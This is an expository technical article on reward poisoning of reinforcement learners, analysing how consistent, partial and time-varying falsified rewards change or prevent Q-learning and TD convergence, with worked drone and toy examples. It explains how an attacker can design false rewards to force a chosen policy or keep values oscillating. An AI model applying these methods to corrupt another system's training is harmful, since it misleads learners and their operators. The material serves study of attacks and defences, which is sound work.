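# Reward poisoning attacks on reinforcement learners and their effect on Q-learning convergence

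## Q-learning and the ways a reward can be falsified

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Reward poisoning is the deliberate falsification of that reward. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the oldest and most studied reinforcement learning algorithms. Under fairly mild conditions, it finds the best possible behaviour if the rewards are genuine.

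Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, give the example of a drone whose reward depends on its distance to a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who spoofs the GPS by broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals can give the drone wrong coordinates, so that good moves earn low rewards and bad moves earn high ones. The attack falsifies only the reward, while the motors still work and the learning algorithm runs as programmed.

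### The learner and its table

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To keep the total reward finite even if the task runs forever, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 scales down later rewards, so that a reward of 1 is worth γ if it comes one step later and γ² if it comes two steps later.

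A small version of the drone problem can illustrate both Q-learning and reward falsification. The drone is either far from its destination or near it, and it can advance or hold. Advancing from far brings it near, while advancing from near overshoots and leaves it far again. Holding keeps it where it is. The reward is 1 for a step that ends near and 0 for one that ends far. The reward formula also includes a penalty of −3 for leaving the permitted airspace, though neither action leads there. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The drone reads its state from a camera, so the GPS data affect only the reward.

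The Q-value Q(s,a) is the discounted total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The true table of these values, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For the drone, holding near the destination forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Advancing from far earns 1 and then 0.9 × 10, which is also 10. The two mistakes, holding when far and advancing when near, each waste one step and are worth 9. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and another action there, and here it is 1 in both states.

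Someone who knows P and r can solve the equation by value iteration: start with any table, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat. A learner usually knows neither. The course notes *Q-Learning* describe the algorithm's main idea as replacing the expectation in that calculation with an unbiased sample. The learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r, sees the next state s′, and changes one entry of its table:

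$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

The step size α is the weight Q-learning gives to the new observation. The bracketed term is the target, an estimate that combines one new reward with the learner's current value for the next state.

Suppose that midway through training the drone's Q-table has 4 for advancing when far, 3.5 for holding when far, and 6 for the better action when near, and that α is 0.5. The drone advances from far and arrives near. With the honest reward of 1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the entry for advancing rises to 5.2. If an attacker instead spoofs the GPS so that the drone appears to have left its airspace, the reward becomes −3, the target is 2.4, and the entry falls to 3.2. The next time the drone is far, it holds and receives the honest reward of 0 in either case.

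| Entry for the far state | Before | After an honest 1 | After a false −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance (first update) | 4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Hold (second update, honest reward) | 3.5 | 4.09 | 3.325 |

The false reward was off by 4, so it moved the entry by 4α = 2, which was enough to reverse the order of the two actions. An attack can also lower the values of actions whose rewards it didn't falsify. In the second row, the reward for holding is unaltered, but its entry is still lower because its target uses the best entry for the far state, which the attack had already lowered.

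The reversal may not last. Even if every advance from far gave a reward of −3, advancing would still be the right choice, with a value of −3 + 9 = 6 compared with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for waiting a step first. A table from halfway through training is therefore poor evidence of what an attack achieves, and one has to know the values it eventually settles on.

### The honest convergence theorem

In 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that with honest rewards the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 on a finite MDP. The theorem, in the form in which people now usually state it, has three conditions:

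- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes at its visits sum to infinity, while their squares sum to a finite number.
- The rewards have bounded variance.

The first condition rules out a learner that stops exploring. Suppose the drone starts in the far state with a table of zeros, breaks ties in favour of holding, and always takes the action with the highest entry. Holding earns 0, so its entry stays at 0 and the drone holds forever, never learning that advancing would earn more. In practice, a learner avoids this by taking a random action some of the time. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the condition on step sizes already implies this one, since the step sizes cannot have an infinite sum over a finite number of visits.

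If the step sizes sum to infinity, the weight of the learner's initial guess goes to zero. Each visit multiplies the weight of the old entry by 1 − α, and the product of these factors is at most e raised to minus the sum of the step sizes. If the step sizes shrink too fast, some of the initial guess remains. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, its weight never falls below half, however much experience the drone collects.

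The squared step sizes must have a finite sum so that random errors in the targets average out. Each target depends on which next state was sampled and on any noise in the reward, and the update multiplies the variance of that error by α². With a constant step size of 0.5 and noisy rewards, the entry never settles, because the last few observations always carry most of the weight. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements.

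Bounded variance keeps any single observation from being extreme enough to undo this averaging. The original proof assumed that rewards never exceed a fixed size, but two years later Tsitsiklis showed that the weaker condition of finite variance is enough. This is the only one of the three conditions that an attacker can break directly, by injecting larger and larger false rewards.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has also proved the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. The conditions are narrower. The learner follows one fixed policy while it learns, that policy can lead from any state-action pair to any other without locking into a cycle, and the step size at time t is 1/(t+2) raised to a power between 2/3 and 1. Zhang calls that range an artifact of the proof technique. The step size also depends on one counter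 for the whole table, as in most software, whereas older proofs kept a separate counter for each pair.

For poisoning, the fixed policy is the more important restriction. If a learner instead chooses actions from its own Q-table, false rewards that change the table can also change which experience it gathers next. The classical convergence theorem covers this case only if the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair.

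*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that the table converges to $Q^*$ and that the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest entry in each state, is therefore optimal in the limit.

### Why there is only one limit

Let T be the Bellman operator, the rule that takes a table Q and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed from it. $Q^*$ is a fixed point of T, a table that T leaves unchanged. T is also a contraction: it brings any two tables closer together by a factor of at least γ. The distance here is the max norm, the largest absolute entry of the difference between the tables. Regehr and Ayoub prove it in a few lines, which come down to this:

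$$|TQ_1(s,a)-TQ_2(s,a)| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl|\max_b Q_1(s',b)-\max_b Q_2(s',b)\bigr| \le \gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|$$

The reward r(s,a) appears in both terms on the left and cancels, leaving a difference between two maxima. That difference cannot exceed the largest difference between corresponding entries. Averaging over next states cannot raise this bound, and multiplying by γ lowers it.

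T therefore has at most one fixed point. If two different tables were both fixed points, T would leave them unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. Banach's fixed point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists and that repeated application of T approaches it from any starting table. For the drone, an all-zero table begins 10 away from $Q^*$. One application of T reduces the error to 9, the next reduces it to 8.1, and after 22 applications it is below 1.

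Q-learning applies T only through noisy samples, one entry at a time, so its error falls less smoothly. A proof sketch in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPS* (2026) illustrates how the error can still converge to zero, though for a related problem and with a weighted max norm. Suppose that from some time on the error stays below a bound X. The contraction pulls it toward, say, 0.9X, while the accumulated noise eventually stays under a small fraction of X, say 0.04X. The error therefore drops below 0.98X, and the argument repeats with this new bound. The bounds shrink to zero, so the error does too.

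This reasoning does not require the rewards to be true, because a false reward cancels just as a true one does. Huang and Zhu showed that if a bounded attack always reports the same false reward for the same state and action, Q-learning still converges and the attack changes only the limit.

### Aim, knowledge and power

Huang and Zhu describe two aims for an attacker, stated here in rewards rather than the costs they use, which reverses the sign. The first is to minimise the true reward the learner collects under the policy it learned from false signals. The second is to make the learner adopt exactly the attacker's target policy. Both objectives subtract the cost of the attack. Their later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020), adds the aim of making the algorithm diverge. An attacker with a target policy needs the Q-table to converge to values that produce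 that policy, whereas one who only wants to degrade the learner may accept a table that never converges. More recent work mostly concerns target policies. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes a target policy and a limited budget in its definition of reward poisoning.

On knowledge, the 2019 paper by Huang and Zhu distinguishes four attackers:

- An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities, the true reward of every state-action pair, and everything that has happened so far.
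- A peer attacker knows what the learner knows, which is the states, actions and true rewards up to now.
- An ignorant attacker sees only the stream of rewards.
- A blind attacker sees nothing.

These differences limit what a false reward can depend on. A peer can punish one action in one state, but an ignorant attacker must change all rewards of the same size in the same way. This is enough in the drone problem. If the attacker reports 0 for every 1 and 1 for every 0, the best policy under the false rewards is to stay far away permanently. The attack works because the reward happens to encode the only information the attacker needs. A blind attacker who subtracts a constant from every reward doesn't change the best policy, since in a task without an end this lowers every entry of the limiting table equally. A blind attacker who replaces every reward with 0 leaves the drone nothing to learn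 from, but cannot teach it a chosen route.

An attacker who knows everything may still be limited in what it can change. Huang and Zhu mention attackers who can alter the reward signal only in certain states, or can only flip its sign. Most work on the subject considers one of two limits. In the first, the attacker may change every reward, but each by at most a per-step bound Δ. Zhang and colleagues used this constraint in 2020, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show how their own analysis can accommodate it. In the second, the attacker may replace only a share ε of the rewards, called the corruption fraction, but may replace them with any values.

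The two kinds of falsification affect a learner that averages rewards very differently. For an action whose honest reward is always 1, an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ = 0.1 can only move the average to between 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker who can replace a fraction ε = 0.01 of the rewards with any number can use −300 and lower the average to about −2. A larger negative number would lower it further, so the damage to plain Q-learning is unbounded unless something limits the size of the rewards it accepts. However, a reward of −300 is easy to notice, while a single reward of 0.9 does not reveal the attack, so the two call for different defences.

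Many papers instead measure an attack by the total change it makes to the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the absolute changes over all steps and ask whether that sum can grow more slowly than the number of episodes, which are the separate runs of the task that the learner learns from. The total is a fair measure of effort, but it hides the distinction above, because a total of 100 could be a hundred changes of 1 or a single change of 100.

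### What is not reward poisoning

*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) lists three signals between a learner and its environment that an attacker can target: rewards, state observations and action commands. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets, adding the environment and the policy itself. If the attacker falsifies the observed state, the learner credits a true reward to the wrong state. If the attacker interferes with a drone's motors, the drone does something other than what it chose and learns a distorted picture of what its actions do. In pure reward poisoning, the recorded states and actions are all correct, and only the rewards may be false.

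Real attacks do not always fit into just one of these categories. As the 2020 chapter notes, a learner that computes its reward from its observations will get a false reward whenever it gets a false observation. The drone above avoids this only because it has a camera. If it also navigated by GPS, the same spoofing would corrupt both its state and its reward, and results about reward poisoning alone would no longer apply.

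Sensors can also fail without an attacker. Everitt and colleagues studied rewards corrupted by faulty sensors and software bugs in 2017, and Wang and colleagues studied randomly perturbed rewards in 2018. Huang and Zhu distinguish both from their own work because neither involves intent. A sensor that always misreads in one state has the same effect on the update as an attacker who always falsifies the reward there, but intent changes the pattern of errors one should expect. Random errors that average to zero leave $Q^*$ unchanged, and the shrinking step sizes remove their effect. An attacker will choose errors that do not average out, in the states where they do the most harm.

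An agent can also learn the wrong behavior from accurate rewards. In 2016 Clark and Amodei described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that kept circling in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. In their 2020 chapter, Huang and Zhu classify this case as corruption of cost signals, which seems a mistake because the game delivered the points its designers had specified. The specification was at fault, so securing the reward channel would have changed nothing.

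Some changes to the reward do no harm. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell studied potential-based reward shaping, which trainers use to speed up learning. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Along any path the discounted additions cancel in pairs until only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every Q-value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

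If Φ is 5 for the near state and 0 for the far one, the reward for advancing from far rises from 1 to 5.5, and the reward for overshooting falls from 0 to −5. The new Q-values are 10 and 9 in the far state and 5 and 4 in the near state, so the best action in each state stays the same. Changing only the original reward for holding near the destination, from 1 to 0.4, is a much smaller falsification, but it makes repeatedly overshooting and coming back the best policy. The size of a falsification is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows its direction.

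### Where the subject came from

Researchers first studied how to choose rewards that produce a particular policy in a cooperative setting. In 2008 and 2009, Haoqi Zhang, David Parkes and co-authors studied policy teaching, in which an interested party with a limited budget adds incentives to an agent's rewards so that the agent will want to follow a desired policy. The incentives were real payments, and the agent was a planner that already knew its environment. In 2018, Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues studied false rewards given to agents that were still learning. They attacked bandits, which are in effect single-state MDPs, and showed that an attacker could make standard algorithms choose a target action almost every time, with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

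Bandit problems have no next state, so a false reward cannot spread from one entry of a value table to another. In 2019, Huang and Zhu studied the harder case of Q-learning, where it can, and Ma and colleagues attacked learners that train on a fixed batch of recorded data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists a steady series of reward-poisoning papers from 2019 to 2025, and fewer papers on poisoned actions and poisoned environments.

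## What Q-learning converges to when the falsification is consistent

When the falsification is consistent, so that the same action in the same state always earns the same false reward, Q-learning converges to the Q-table of an MDP with the false rewards in place of the true ones. Huang and Zhu proved this in 2019 for bounded false costs, and the same argument applies to rewards.

### The same algorithm on a different MDP

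Write $\tilde r(s,a)$ for the reward the attacker reports after action a in state s. The proof has four steps.

1. At each step the learner records a state, an action, a next state and a reward. The attacker falsifies only the reward, which is $\tilde r(s,a)$.
2. Imagine a second MDP with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but with $\tilde r(s,a)$ as its genuine reward. An honest run there would produce the same records with the same probabilities.
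3. Q-learning computes its table from these records and nothing else. It therefore behaves identically in the attacked MDP and in the imagined one.
4. The imagined MDP is finite and has bounded rewards, and the step sizes are the learner's own. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the honest convergence theorem applies to it.

The table therefore converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-values of the imagined MDP. Call this limit $\tilde Q$.

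Huang and Zhu prove the result by splitting the update into a pull toward the limit and a noise term:

$$Q_{n+1} = Q_n + \alpha_n\bigl[\tilde T Q_n - Q_n + M_{n+1}\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde T$ is the Bellman operator with the false rewards, and $M_{n+1}$ is the error from using one sampled next state instead of the average over all of them. The false reward doesn't appear in $M_{n+1}$, so the noise still averages to zero. $\tilde T$ is a contraction for the same reason as $T$. This version of the algorithm updates every entry at every step from simulated next states, so it doesn't need exploration.

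The requirement that the false rewards be bounded adds little here, because a finite MDP has finitely many state-action pairs and any finite list of numbers is bounded. Consistency does matter, because without it there may be no single imagined MDP whose Q-values the table can converge to.

Huang and Zhu call consistent attacks "stealthy" and describe them as hard to detect, but their definition requires only that the false reward be repeatable. A learner that compares the rewards it has received for one state-action pair will find no contradiction, but a defender who knows the true reward will notice the change on the first visit. The definition also doesn't limit the size of the falsification, so reporting −1,000,000 every time the drone advances would count as stealthy. If honest rewards are noisy, as GPS distances are, a reward that never varies is a warning sign.

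*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls attacks of this kind "non-adaptive". It describes the falsification as an amount added to the honest reward, which would leave any noise in place. The four steps also apply in that case if the mean reward replaces the reward.

### How far the table can move

Let Δ be the largest change the attacker makes to any reward. Huang and Zhu showed that no entry of the limiting table can then move by more than Δ/(1−γ). To see why, subtract the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ from the one for $\tilde Q$:

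$$|\tilde Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)| \le |\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)| + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl|\max_b \tilde Q(s',b)-\max_b Q^*(s',b)\bigr|$$

The first term on the right is at most Δ. The second is at most γ times the largest difference between the two tables. Since this holds for every entry, it holds for the entry where the tables differ most, which gives

$$\|\tilde Q-Q^*\| \le \Delta + \gamma\,\|\tilde Q-Q^*\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\tilde Q-Q^*\| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

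In their 2020 chapter, Huang and Zhu name this theorem "No Butterfly Effect" because a tiny falsification can't cause a large change in the limit. The multiplier in the bound grows with γ, from 10 when γ is 0.9 to 100 when γ is 0.99. The error doesn't grow relative to the range of Q-values, because rewards between 0 and 1 give Q-values between 0 and 1/(1−γ). But the gaps between actions may not grow with that range. In the drone problem, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the best Q-values from 10 to 100, while the gap in each state stays at 1. The bound is therefore less useful for determining which action ranks highest when the learner is far-sighted.

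No smaller bound holds in general, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker can reach this one by adding Δ to every reward or subtracting Δ from every reward. Suppose the attacker adds Δ. If every entry of $Q^*$ rises by Δ/(1−γ), the right-hand side of the Bellman equation rises by Δ + γΔ/(1−γ), which equals Δ/(1−γ), so the raised table is the new fixed point. In the drone problem, an attacker who subtracts 0.5 from every reward lowers the table from 10, 9, 10 and 9 to 5, 4, 5 and 4. Each value falls by at least half, but the learner makes the same decisions as before.

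Adding a constant is a special case of the potential-based shaping described earlier, with the same potential in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping also shifts all of a state's entries equally in the soft Q-function, a variant for learners that are rewarded for acting randomly.

An attacker can reach the bound without falsifying every reward. If the attacker lowers only the reward for holding near the destination, from 1 to 0.9, the entry for that action falls from 10 to 9. The drop is ten times the change in the reward because the drone collects the false reward again at every later step. This change also leaves the policy the same.

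### Small errors that change the policy

Huang and Zhu's 2020 chapter also shows, in contrast to their bound, that two tables can be arbitrarily close and still produce different policies. Stated in terms of rewards, the construction starts with two tables filled with 1s. For any small positive ε, it adds ε/2 to the first table's entry for each action that one policy chooses, and does the same in the second table for another policy. Corresponding entries differ by no more than ε, but a learner that takes the action with the highest entry in each state follows the first policy with the first table and the second policy with the second table. This works for any pair of policies.

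The result is about pairs of tables in general, so it doesn't mean that every environment is fragile. Huang and Zhu also note that if each state has a unique best action, the distance from a given $Q^*$ to the nearest table that produces a different policy is positive. To reverse the ranking of two actions, some entry has to move by at least half the gap between their values. In the drone problem, half the gap is 0.5.

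*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on the rewards used to train language models, proves that when actions tie for best, any reward change in favour of one of them, however small, makes it the unique best. The map from rewards to policies is therefore discontinuous at a tie. This holds even if the learner chooses at random among the tied actions, because its probability of taking the favoured action jumps from a half or less to one.

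An attack can change the learned policy while causing little loss of true reward. If two actions have nearly equal true Q-values, the learner loses almost nothing by taking the worse one once. The loss is also bounded in general. Replacing true rewards with false ones changes the value of any fixed policy by at most Δ/(1−γ). Under the false rewards, the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that is optimal under the true rewards, so under the true rewards it can be worse by at most 2Δ/(1−γ).

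Near-ties in the false table can be much more harmful, because the actions' true values may be far apart. Suppose the true reward for holding near the destination is 1, and the attacker falsifies only that reward. The table shows what Q-learning converges to for several reported rewards, along with the true value of the drone's resulting policy.

| Reported reward for holding near | Advance from far | Hold when far | Hold when near | Overshoot from near | True value of learned policy, starting near |
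|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.48 | 5.32 | 4.79 | 4.80 | 4.79 | 10 |
| 0.47 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

When the reported reward falls from 1 to 0.48, the Q-table entries lose about half their value, but the drone still flies perfectly. When it falls further to 0.47, each entry changes by less than 0.07, but the drone begins to fly back and forth across its destination and loses more than half of its true reward. Judged by the error in the Q-table, the first change would seem serious and the second negligible, although only the second harms the policy.

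### A map made of straight pieces

The same table shows how the limit depends on the false rewards. As the reported reward falls from 1 to 0.474, the entry for holding near falls 10 times as fast as the reward, the entry for advancing from far 9 times as fast, and the other two 8.1 times as fast. Below 0.474, only the entry for holding near continues to fall, and it falls by the same amount as the reward.

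Huang and Zhu derived these slopes in general. Let h(s,a) be the amount the attacker adds to the reward for action a in state s. As long as the learned policy stays the same, the limit moves by

$$\tilde Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a) = h(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,H(s')$$

where H(s′) is the discounted total of the falsifications the learner expects to collect by following its policy from s′ onward. They write H as a matrix inverse applied to the falsifications. The slopes depend on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the policy, but not on the rewards.

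In the drone problem, a drone that keeps holding near collects the falsification at every step, which gives the slope of 10. One that first advances from far starts collecting a step later, which gives 9. One that overshoots, or waits when far, starts two steps later, which gives 8.1. Once the policy changes to flying back and forth, the drone no longer holds near when following it, so the falsification counts only once, in the entry for holding near.

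Each entry of the limiting table is thus a piecewise linear function of the false rewards, and its slopes can change only where the learned policy changes. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, and each entry is the highest value that any policy can achieve from that starting point. Since there are finitely many policies, each entry is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. For example, if x is the reported reward for holding near, the entry for that action is the larger of 10x and x + 4.26.

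An attacker can raise the reward of an action that the learner's policy avoids without affecting any other entry in the Q-table, until that action becomes the best in its state. From then on, the falsification affects every entry from which the learner can reach that state. Huang and Zhu note that it is difficult to know in advance when a falsification will change the learned policy, and they resolve this with a set of inequalities used to design false rewards.

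The map also runs backwards. Given a limiting table and the transition probabilities, the Bellman equation yields the rewards that produced it:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \tilde Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\max_b \tilde Q(s',b)$$

Every table of Q-values therefore comes from exactly one table of rewards. Zhang and colleagues use this to build an attack in which they choose the Q-table first and compute the false rewards from it. A defender who knows the environment's dynamics could also use it to calculate the reported rewards from a converged table, and could then identify the whole falsification if they knew what the rewards should have been. In the third row of the drone's results, for example, the entry for holding near is 4.733 and the best entry in that state is 4.737. Subtracting 0.9 × 4.737 from 4.733 gives 0.47, the reward the attacker reported.

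The one-to-one match holds only for rewards that depend on just the state and action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that $Q^*$ determines the expected reward for each state and action, but not how that reward is distributed among the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases gives the same limit as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Huang and Zhu's 2020 chapter defines consistency for state, action and next state, then drops the next state from the analysis, which does not affect the limit.

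### When only some of the rewards are false

Q-learning can converge even when the falsification is not fully consistent. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, consider an attacker who can replace only a random share of the rewards. Under this attack, which statisticians call the Huber model, the learner receives the true reward with probability 1−ε and, with probability ε, a draw from a distribution the attacker has chosen for that state and action. The same action in the same state earns different rewards on different visits, so the attack isn't "stealthy" by Huang and Zhu's definition.

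Q-learning still converges when the falsification is consistent. It receives a noisy reward whose mean is (1−ε) times the true mean plus ε times the mean of the attacker's distribution. Maity and Mitra observe that this is ordinary Q-learning on an MDP with shifted mean rewards, so the classical theorem applies and the Q-table converges to that MDP's Q-values. The attacker's distribution must have finite variance, as the true rewards must in the classical theorem.

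Their second theorem shows that the error in the limit can be as large as the attacker likes, even when ε is small. The proof is an example with five states and two actions, left and right:

- In state 1, going left earns d and going right earns −d, where d is a positive number. Left leads to state 2 with probability p and otherwise to state 5, and right has a symmetric outcome.
- States 2 and 3 earn 1 per step whatever the learner does. The process stays there with probability p and otherwise moves on to state 4 or 5.
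- States 4 and 5 earn 0, and the process never leaves them.

What follows state 1 is worth the same amount after either action, β = pγ/(1−γp). The true Q-values in state 1 are therefore d + β for left and −d + β for right, and left is better by 2d. The attacker falsifies rewards in state 1 only. With probability ε it reports −C for left and C for right, where

$$C = \frac{(2-\varepsilon)\,d+\kappa}{\varepsilon}$$

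and κ is any positive number the attacker chooses.

If d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 1, then C = 2.99/0.01 = 299. The mean reward for going left becomes 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2, and the mean for going right becomes +2. Each entry for state 1 moves by 3, which is 2d + κ, and the best action changes from left to right. With κ = 997, the error would be 999, but this would require false rewards of about 100,000.

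The attacker can change the decision with a C well below 299. Left stops being the better action once its mean reward falls below zero, which happens when C passes 99. At that point the error in the table is only 1. Raising C further makes the Q-values more wrong without changing what the learner does in state 1.

The effect can be slow to appear. If one reward in a hundred is false, a learner has an even chance of seeing none in its first 69 visits to a given entry, and its estimate is correct until it sees one. The observed rewards for going left have a standard deviation of about 30, so even a plain average of 10,000 of them has a typical error of about 0.3. The convergence theorem gives only the limit of the estimates, not how long they take to approach it.

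If each false reward differs from the true reward by at most M, the mean rewards shift by at most εM, and the earlier bound limits the error to εM/(1−γ). In the five-state example, the error is εM because the learner never returns to state 1, so the falsification enters its return only once.

Because the map from mean rewards to Q-tables is one-to-one, an attacker who knows the environment can make Q-learning converge to a Q-table of their choice for any ε above zero. They work out the mean rewards that produce the table and set the means of the false rewards to match. The size of the false rewards needed is proportional to 1/ε, so when ε is small, trimmed means can help by limiting the influence of extreme rewards on an average. Even so, Maity and Mitra (2025) prove in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* that no method can guarantee an error below the order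 of √ε/(1−γ) if honest rewards are noisy.

### The same attack on the evaluation of a fixed policy

Some learners only estimate how much reward a given policy will yield, without looking for a better one. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ). After each step, it adds the reward to γ times its estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way toward that sum. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction it passes back to states visited earlier. When there are too many states for a table, it estimates each state's value as a weighted sum of a few numerical features of that state.

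Huang and Zhu's 2020 chapter shows that TD(λ) with such features also converges under bounded, consistent falsification. Let η(s) be the change to the reward in state s, V the true values of the policy and $\tilde V$ the estimates the learner ends up with. Then

$$\|\tilde V-V\|_D \le \frac{\|\eta\|_D}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma-2\lambda\gamma)}}\;e$$

where e is the smallest error that any weighting of the features could achieve. The subscript D marks a root-mean-square size in which each state counts according to how often the policy visits it. A large falsification in a state the policy rarely enters therefore counts for little, whereas in the max norm it would count in full.

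The attack term is proportional to the falsification and doesn't contain λ. The other term is present even without an attack, and with γ = 0.9 its multiplier falls from about 2.3 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1. The printed proof cancels a matrix that has no inverse, but the bound is correct. The missing step is a projection onto the features, which never increases the size of a vector in this norm.

Huang and Zhu conclude that λ doesn't affect the algorithm's robustness. This is right for the worst case if the features can represent a constant, because adding the same amount to every reward then raises the estimates by exactly that amount divided by 1−γ, whatever λ is. For other attacks, an upper bound without λ doesn't show that every λ is equally robust.

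Huang and Zhu tested the result on a random walk over 20 states in a row, again with costs. The cost rises from 1 at one end to 10 in the middle and falls back to 1 at the other end, γ is 0.9, and the learner fits a quadratic curve to the 20 values from 100,000 steps of experience. The attacker changes the cost of the last state from 1 to 20. This raises the expected discounted cost, averaged over the states, from 55 to 64.5 and makes the fitted curve inaccurate at states far from the falsified one. The error reaches those states partly because the false cost spreads to neighbouring states through the walk, and partly because a curve with only three parameters can't bend at one end without moving elsewhere. Huang and Zhu also drew 100 random falsifications for TD(1), and the errors were consistent with the bound.

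Maity and Mitra (2025) give a parallel result for random corruption in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, which studies TD(0) when an attacker replaces each reward with probability ε. The learner's weights converge to (1−ε) times the honest limit plus ε times the limit that the false rewards alone would produce. The limits combine this way because the policy is fixed. With no choice of best action, the map from rewards to values is linear throughout. The attacker can place the limit anywhere by choosing the false rewards, and in their simulation, corrupting only one reward in a thousand made the estimates badly wrong.

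## What happens when the falsification changes over time

If the attacker falsifies rewards consistently, the learner in effect faces a different MDP, and Q-learning learns that one. If the false reward for an action varies from visit to visit, there may be no such MDP, and the Q-values may never converge. But if the attacker changes each reward by at most Δ, the Q-values cannot end up far from $Q^*$.

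### Where the convergence proof breaks

The convergence proof in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) treats the sampling error in each update as noise, which must have mean zero given everything that has happened so far. Honest rewards and consistent false ones both meet this requirement.

A time-varying attack adds an amount δₜ to the reward at step t. If we treat δₜ as noise, the noise no longer has mean zero. If we treat it as part of the Bellman operator, the operator changes from step to step. Each version is still a contraction but has its own fixed point, so the updates move the Q-table toward a point that keeps changing. Huang and Zhu note that the cost in the update needs a time index when the attack isn't "stealthy", and their convergence lemma doesn't cover that case.

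The failure of a proof doesn't show that the Q-values fail to converge. A very small example does.

### Two actions that never settle

Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, A and B, with true rewards 1 and 0.95. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the attacker may change each reward by at most Δ = 0.1. The attacker alternates between two consistent falsifications, one favouring A and the other favouring B.

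| Phase | Reported reward for A | Reported reward for B | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 9.95 |
| Favouring A | 1.1 | 0.85 | 11 | 10.75 |
| Favouring B | 0.9 | 1.05 | 10.35 | 10.5 |

Within each phase, the learner runs ordinary Q-learning, starting from the table it had when the phase began. However late a phase starts, the remaining step sizes have an infinite sum, so the attacker can bring the table as close to the phase's limit as it likes by making the phase long enough. If the attacker switches each time both entries are within 0.05 of their limits for the current phase, the entry for A is above 10.9 infinitely often and below 10.5 infinitely often, so it does not converge, and the greedy action flips in every phase.

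The phases have to get longer because the step sizes shrink. Suppose the learner starts from a table of zeros and updates both entries every time, with step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Both targets contain the same term, 0.9 times the best entry, which cancels from the difference between the entries. That difference is therefore the average of the reported reward differences so far, with the initial zero counted as one more observation. To reverse its sign, the attacker must report new differences that outweigh all the earlier ones. Phases that end after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 updates are long enough for A to finish its phases about 0.21 ahead and B to finish its phases about 0.11 ahead.

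The level of the entries moves far more slowly than their difference, because nine tenths of every target comes from the table. With these step sizes, the number of updates must grow about a thousandfold to halve the distance to a new level. After a switch from A to B, it would have to grow roughly 250-millionfold to bring both entries within 0.05 of their limits. An attacker who only wants the greedy action to flip can switch much sooner.

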